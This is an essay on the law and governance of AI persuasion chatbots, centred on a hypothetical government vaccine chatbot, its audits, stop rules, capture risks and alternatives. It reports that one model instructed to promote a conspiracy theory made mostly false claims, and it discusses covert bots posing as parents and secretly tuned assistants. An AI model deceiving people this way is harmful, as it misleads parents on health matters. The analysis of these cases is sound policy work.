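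These laws leave a large gap for prosocial persuasion. If a charity's bots posed as parents and argued that the measles vaccine is safe, they would not be selling anything or seeking votes, so California's bot law would not apply. The law would apply if the bots urged Californians to vote for a school vaccine rule in a referendum.

Automated phone calls face stricter rules. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, callers generally need a person's consent before they call a mobile phone with an artificial voice, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that the rule covers AI-generated voices. Recipients can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. A charity that made 100,000 such calls without consent could owe $50 million.

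Texting is less restricted. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the Act's rules on automatic dialling to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence, so they usually don't cover a campaign that texts people from an existing list. Carriers and some states have their own rules.

The Act doesn't apply to federal agencies themselves, but their contractors can be liable. In 2016 the Supreme Court refused to grant blanket immunity to a marketing firm over a campaign that texted people to recruit for the Navy. The Act also makes an exception for emergencies, which the FCC applied in 2020 to calls and texts from health officials about Covid-19. Health officials could argue that the exception also applies during a measles outbreak, but it would more clearly cover urgent information than a long attempt to persuade. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, judges in private lawsuits no longer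 have to accept the FCC's reading of the Act, so earlier rulings are a less reliable guide.

### Research ethics and platform rules

Researchers often face tighter rules than campaigners. The US Common Rule covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. An ethics board can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the study would not be practicable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Some harmless experiments on adults can skip full review, but those that involve deception qualify only if participants agree beforehand to be misled.

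The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A charity that ran covert bots only to change minds would not be doing research, so it could lawfully skip the review that a university would need before testing the same bots on a few hundred people. Companies can also avoid this review. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this affected the emotions they expressed. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

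The AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used only for scientific research. The European Commission gives studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI as an example. But the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory could study a deceptive chatbot with volunteers, but a secret test on a live forum, like the Zurich team's on Reddit, would have to comply with the Act if it took place in the EU. Researchers would still have to follow data protection law.

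Platforms add rules of their own. Meta bans networks of fake accounts that mislead people about who is behind them, and other large platforms have similar policies. These rules are contract terms rather than criminal laws. A platform can close accounts that break them and may be able to sue. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that researchers who wanted to test for discrimination with fake job-seeker profiles would not violate the main federal hacking law by breaking a website's terms. In the EU, the largest platforms must also by law assess and reduce the risks from deliberate manipulation of their services, which gives them a reason to look for fake accounts.

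### Britain

Britain has no general AI statute like the EU's, and no general duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Its data protection law is still similar to the GDPR. Since November 2023, paid online political advertisements have had to show who is behind them, as have some unpaid posts by parties, candidates and registered campaigners. Government publicity must be objective and not serve a party.

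In the last 28 days before a national referendum, ministers and public bodies generally may not publish material that argues for one side. The £9 million leaflet about EU membership was lawful partly because the government sent it out before this period began. A ministry's chatbot would create a new problem because it would keep publishing answers until someone switched it off or changed its instructions.

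Britain also bans political advertising on television and radio, even by charities. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld the ban after regulators had kept an animal rights group's advertisement off television. The ban covers only broadcasting, so the group could make its case through a chatbot on its website.

### The three campaigns

The law treats the three campaigns roughly as follows:

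| Campaign | Clearly lawful | Clearly unlawful | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency's labelled vaccine chatbot | Arguing for the vaccine with accurate claims | In the EU, profiling parents by their beliefs without a legal basis | How much it can leave out before true claims become deceptive |
| Charity's undisclosed forum bots | In most of the US, arguing that the vaccine is safe | Raising money with invented stories; in California, deceiving people to win votes | Exactly how the EU's disclosure duties apply to the charity |
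| AI company's quiet tuning | In the US, openly giving its assistant a viewpoint | Using deception likely to cause significant harm in the EU | Secretly favouring a harmless or political cause |

The health agency has the strongest legal position, provided that it sticks to vaccine safety. In the EU, it would need a label and a legal basis for handling parents' data. An American federal agency would have to put its name on anything it wrote for others to share. If the chatbot gave advice about a particular child, regulators might treat it as a medical device, which would bring further rules. The agency would most easily get into legal trouble by extending the chatbot's brief from the vaccine to the school rule while a bill or referendum was pending.

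The charity's bots would almost certainly violate the spirit of Article 50, but the charity could dispute which duty applies to it. The law requires whoever supplies a system under their own name or trademark to build in an AI notice, and secret bots carry neither. The charity might argue that the supplier is the company whose model it used. A regulator could answer that the charity had the bots developed for its own use and shouldn't benefit from hiding its name. The regulator could also argue that the bots' comments were AI text published to inform the public about a matter of public interest, and that the charity had to label them whoever supplied the system. The ban on manipulation would apply only if significant harm was likely.

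In the US, the charity could probably run the same bots legally if they asked for neither money nor votes, though this would still break most platforms' rules. If a federal agency paid for the bots, the ban on covert propaganda would apply to that money, because the spending laws cover work by private contractors. The charity's lawyers might defend the bots by citing Margaret McIntyre's right to hand out unsigned leaflets. But McIntyre only left her name off some of her leaflets. The bots would invent people and experiences, and the courts have not decided whether the right to anonymity protects that.

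The AI company's tuning is the hardest to fit into existing law. Its users already know they are talking to an AI, so Article 50 doesn't help them. If the cause were vaccination, the company could argue that the ban on manipulation didn't apply because significant harm was unlikely. The EU also requires suppliers of the most advanced models to address the risk of harmful manipulation, as Xinhua reported, but regulators would have to decide whether a slight lean towards a good cause is harmful.

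Trying to influence an election would carry more legal risk. If the company tuned its assistant to favour one side of a European referendum, regulators could argue that this was political advertising and, from December 2027, that the assistant was a high-risk system. In the US, companies may spend unlimited amounts supporting candidates independently, but they must report much of that spending, and nobody has settled how to value a sentence in an assistant's instructions for that purpose.

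American regulators might have a better case if the company had promised to be neutral. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers about something that matters to their choices, and a company's published rules for its assistant could be evidence of what it promised. A company that made no such promise would be harder to pursue, so the law may give companies a reason to promise less. Either way, the FTC would first have to find out about the tuning.

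## Keeping the operator in check

A parliament could make a national vaccine chatbot reasonably accountable by limiting what it may argue, letting outsiders read its conversations, and giving someone other than the operator the power to switch it off. These safeguards work best against mistakes and gradual drift. They would slow, but not stop, a later government that controlled parliament and wanted the chatbot to argue for something else.

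### From approval to closure

Suppose parliament creates an independent vaccine commission to run the chatbot, with a scientific panel to approve its claims. The law should give the commission one measurable goal, such as vaccinating more of the children aged one to five who have missed their measles vaccine. A vaguer goal, such as "improving confidence in vaccines", would give the commission an excuse to argue for the school rule, and nobody could tell when it had finished its work. The law should also set a date, perhaps three years away, when the chatbot will close unless parliament votes to keep it.

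The staff who run the chatbot shouldn't decide what it argues. They will want good vaccination figures, so they may be tempted to drop the sentence about seizures. The panel should control the list of claims, and a separate team that reports to parliament should measure the results. This arrangement is slow, so the staff should be able to withdraw a claim immediately if new safety evidence appears, and should need the panel's approval only to add one.

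The commission should publish every version of the chatbot's instructions, with the reason for each change and the name of whoever approved it. Journalists could then spot a new sentence about the school rule within days. Publication may make the chatbot less persuasive, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the effect of such disclosures could weaken as people get used to them. Because instructions don't determine everything a model does, auditors also need their own access to ask the chatbot the same few hundred questions every week and look for changes in its answers.

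Parents need a simple way to report a wrong answer from within the conversation. A nurse should handle any report about a particular child's safety the same day. When the commission confirms an error, it should publish a correction and send it to every parent who received the answer and left contact details. Correcting errors needn't undo the effect of the chatbot's accurate claims. When Costello and colleagues corrected their AI's false claims after it had argued against a conspiracy theory, people's belief in the theory stayed down.

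The commission also needs stop rules, because governments find it hard to end a campaign that isn't working. Between 1998 and 2004 the US Congress spent more than $1 billion on a national campaign against youth drug use, mostly on advertising. The official evaluation found no evidence that it reduced marijuana use. In 2006 Congress's own auditors recommended limiting the money until the campaign could show results, but Congress kept funding it for several more years. Parliament could write rules like these into the law before the chatbot's launch (the thresholds are only examples):

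| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An answer could have seriously harmed a child | The chatbot stops discussing that topic the same day |
| More than 1 in 100 conversations contain a false claim about safety | The chatbot closes until a new audit finds fewer |
| Invited parents trust vaccines less than other parents do | Invitations stop |
| After a year, the chatbot does no better than a reminder | The chatbot closes for good |
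| The end date passes without a vote | The chatbot closes, and the commission deletes any remaining conversations |

The evaluators should decide when a closure rule applies, because the commission's staff would lose their jobs if it closed. After closure, the commission should publish its results and keep its web address so that nobody selling fake cures can take it over.

### Measuring the effect

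To measure the chatbot's effect, the commission has to choose some parents at random not to invite. Evaluators would compare them with everyone it invited, including parents who ignored or resented the invitation. The uninvited parents would still get the ministry's ordinary reminders, and could receive an invitation after the trial.

The main outcome should be vaccinations recorded in the national register. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI can have sizeable effects on political behaviour, but noted that research in other fields has often found that effects on attitudes differ from effects on behaviour. The evaluators should check the register after six months and again after a year, in case the chatbot only brought forward vaccinations that would have happened anyway.

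Small effects need very large trials. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 30% of overdue children would get the vaccine within six months without the chatbot. A tenth of invited parents use it, and this raises vaccination among their children by 5 percentage points. The gain across all invited families is then a tenth of 5, or 0.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

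**n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²**

children, where p is the vaccination rate and d is the gain, both written as fractions. (The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the significance level and the chance of detection.) Here n is 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.005², or 134,400, so the trial needs about 269,000 children. A country with 600,000 births a year, where a tenth of children miss the vaccine, would have only about 300,000 overdue children aged one to five.

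Doubling uptake to 20% would cut the number of children needed in each group to 33,600. At the 1.7% reply rate of the American text campaign, the number would be about 4.7 million. The commission could never find out whether a campaign with a response that low had worked, which is a good reason not to run one.

Surveys can detect moderate damage to trust with fewer people. A survey with 10,000 people in each group could detect a one-point fall if answers to a question about trust had a standard deviation of about 25 points, similar to that in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The evaluators should ask about trust separately from beliefs about vaccines, because the two don't always change together.

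An average can also hide harm to particular groups. In their experiments on the two shootings, Costello and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the effect differed between Democrats and Republicans. A vaccine commission would need to check language minorities and towns with low coverage. It should choose a few groups in advance, because if it checks twenty, at least one will probably appear harmed by chance alone. In a language group with 5,000 overdue children, half of them invited, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 points or more. The commission would learn more about a group that small from complaints and interviews.

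Auditors should read a random sample of conversations as well as the ones that look risky. If they read 300 and find no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 cases in 100,000 conversations. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number checked. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, auditors would have to read 3,000 conversations and find no cases, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. An AI could help by flagging doubtful claims, but it should be a different model from the one that checks the chatbot's replies, or it may miss the same errors.

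### When someone else takes control

The most serious danger is capture, in which a later government, funder or owner takes control of the system and uses it for another goal. Even if the commission did everything right for three years, people with the opposite aims could take over the audience it had built.

Something similar happened to American vaccine advice in 2025. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines and appointed his own. When the agency rewrote its web page on autism that November, its scientists had no part in the change, according to a former senior official quoted in NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). Doctors quoted in CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates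 say CDC no longer trustworthy* said people could no longer trust the agency. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, but the agency added an asterisk to it. A mandate that protects a chatbot's wording could fail in the same way, so it should protect the procedure for deciding what the evidence shows.

The courts have provided some protection. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) describes a March order against changes to the childhood vaccine schedule, in a case brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics and others. But Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that in August President Trump responded to a legal setback with an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children. He publicly blamed vaccines for a rise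 in autism, although Kennedy had produced no evidence of this, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

A judge also blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving on the committee. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that when the government appealed in October, its lawyer argued that the block was keeping the committee from meeting. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one appeal judge could not tell what authority the order rested on. Even a successful legal defence can therefore leave a country without a working panel.

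If the CDC had been running a popular vaccine chatbot, the agency's new leaders could have reversed the chatbot's position by editing its instructions. The chatbot would then have argued for the new position with every worried parent who came back.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date, ensures that a forgotten system closes, but it is weaker when politicians want to keep the system. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire after four years, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A sunset clause also doesn't stop a minister from misusing the chatbot before the law expires.

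Requiring parliament to vote on every renewal and every change of goal helps more, because a minister can't redirect the chatbot alone and the opposition gets a public debate. It doesn't help if the minister's party has a loyal majority. Parliament could demand a two-thirds vote, but in countries such as Britain a later parliament could repeal that requirement by a simple majority.

Independent audits reveal when the operator has been captured, provided that the auditors can publish without permission. Kennedy's dismissal of the whole committee shows how easily a minister can remove unwelcome advisers. Long, staggered terms and a rule that auditors can lose their posts only for misconduct would make such removals slower and more embarrassing, but the embarrassment may not deter some governments.

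Parents also need protection from having their conversations reused for other purposes. Singapore's government told users of TraceTogether, its Covid-19 app, that it would use their data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could also obtain the data, and had done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then limited police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes. Deleting conversations is safer than promising not to reuse them, because a new government can't search records that no longer exist. The commission could delete conversations after 90 days, keeping only a small anonymised sample for auditors and a list of the claims each parent had received, which it would need to send corrections.

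The best protection may be to let organizations other than the operator control access to the chatbot's users. If clinics and schools are free to stop inviting parents, a chatbot taken over for a different goal could lose most of its new users within weeks. The company that supplies the model could also refuse to support the new goal. Clinics and schools are a weaker check where the government employs the doctors and teachers.

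A hostile government that took over an existing chatbot would also gain the trust parents already had in it. Supporters can reply that such a government could rent a model and build its own chatbot in a few weeks anyway, but it would then have to earn that trust from the beginning. A country whose health minister can dismiss the scientific panel at will should therefore be very reluctant to build such a chatbot.

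### Rival persuaders

Opponents of vaccination can build chatbots too. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI. Suppose the commission's chatbot reaches 10% of parents and lowers their belief that vaccines cause autism by 10 points, while an activist group's chatbot reaches 12% and raises it by 10. The average belief rises by 0.2 points, compared with 1.2 if the commission had stayed silent. The commission's chatbot prevents most of the rise, but competition could leave both sides spending heavily to cancel each other out.

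Accuracy gives the commission only a limited advantage, since models that were free to lie promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they rebutted them. Costello and colleagues found a clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. After an AI argued against a conspiracy theory, the proportion of participants willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. After an AI argued for the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by at most 9 points with any of the four models. The researchers suggest that debunking may have an advantage where chatbots compete, but committed activists may be less cautious about what they share than the participants were.

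The experiments also didn't test two campaigns against each other. The corrections came closest, and in those the researchers told people that the first AI had misled them. An activist group could use its own chatbot to make the same claim about the commission's chatbot.

Model makers could help by refusing to assist false campaigns. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. But rivals could choose or download a model that refuses less often. The government shouldn't respond by banning its critics' chatbots, because a state that silenced its critics while running its own persuasive chatbot would be far more dangerous than a misleading chatbot. It can require both sides to say who is paying. On a contested policy like the school rule, where the facts don't all favor one side, the better-funded side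 might win, which is another reason to keep the commission out of such disputes.

### Asking for less power

The commission could start by dropping the aim of persuading. Its chatbot would only answer parents' questions and explain the risks and benefits. This might make it only slightly less effective, since Costello and colleagues found in *Just the Facts* that an AI told only to inform people did about as well as one told to persuade them. However, the informing AI still gave arguments against the conspiracy theory, so the study didn't test a fully balanced chatbot.

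A commission judged by how accurately parents understand vaccines, rather than by the number of vaccinations, would have less reason to hide a side effect. But it would help only parents who asked, and it could still be captured, as happened with the CDC's page on autism, which was supposed to provide plain information.

Scientists can't settle the school rule, but AI could help parents find a position they can share. The best-known system for this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. The members see the winner or a few top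 drafts, criticise the statement they prefer, and vote again on revised versions.

Suppose five parents discuss the school rule, and the system has three drafts: send unvaccinated children home always, only during an outbreak, or never. It predicts that two parents would rank the drafts in that order and two in the reverse order. The fifth would put the outbreak rule first and the strict rule second. The outbreak rule then beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one parent ranks it first.

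*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised statements gave minority opinions extra weight. Participants almost never felt pressure to adopt a particular view.

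This gives the operator much less power than a persuader would, because the operator doesn't choose the conclusion. The operator still chooses the question, the training data and how to count votes. People might also misstate their opinions to pull the result their way. Some critics object to the goal itself. Volpe, for example, argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to go on disagreeing.

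The machine also doesn't check facts. If five parents all believed that vaccines cause autism, it might give them a well-written statement of that belief, so it is suited to questions about the school rule but not about the science.

The experiments used groups of up to five people. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could split into 100 tables of ten. The system would look for agreement among the tables' statements in batches of ten, then among the ten results. This is only a proposal, and *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people would still have to read, write and come back as the discussion developed. But ordinary consultation can be slow too. Tessler and colleagues cite the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which improved after public consultation but took 20 years to change.

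Teaching people to resist persuasion gives the operator the least power. One approach, inoculation, shows people weakened examples of manipulative techniques so that they recognise real ones. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about scapegoating and similar techniques. It also cites a meta-analysis which found that the protection can extend to arguments not covered in the lesson.

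The drawback is that people may resist good arguments too. Orchinik and Rand tested their short warning only on political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they don't know how it would affect factual beliefs. Among people who answered an optional question in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, 28% of those who had played the training game named finding information as a bad use of AI, compared with 23% of those who had watched the video. It would be a loss if such wariness put parents off asking AI about vaccines. But parents keep what they have learned when the government changes, so a country that builds a vaccine chatbot should pay for these lessons as well.
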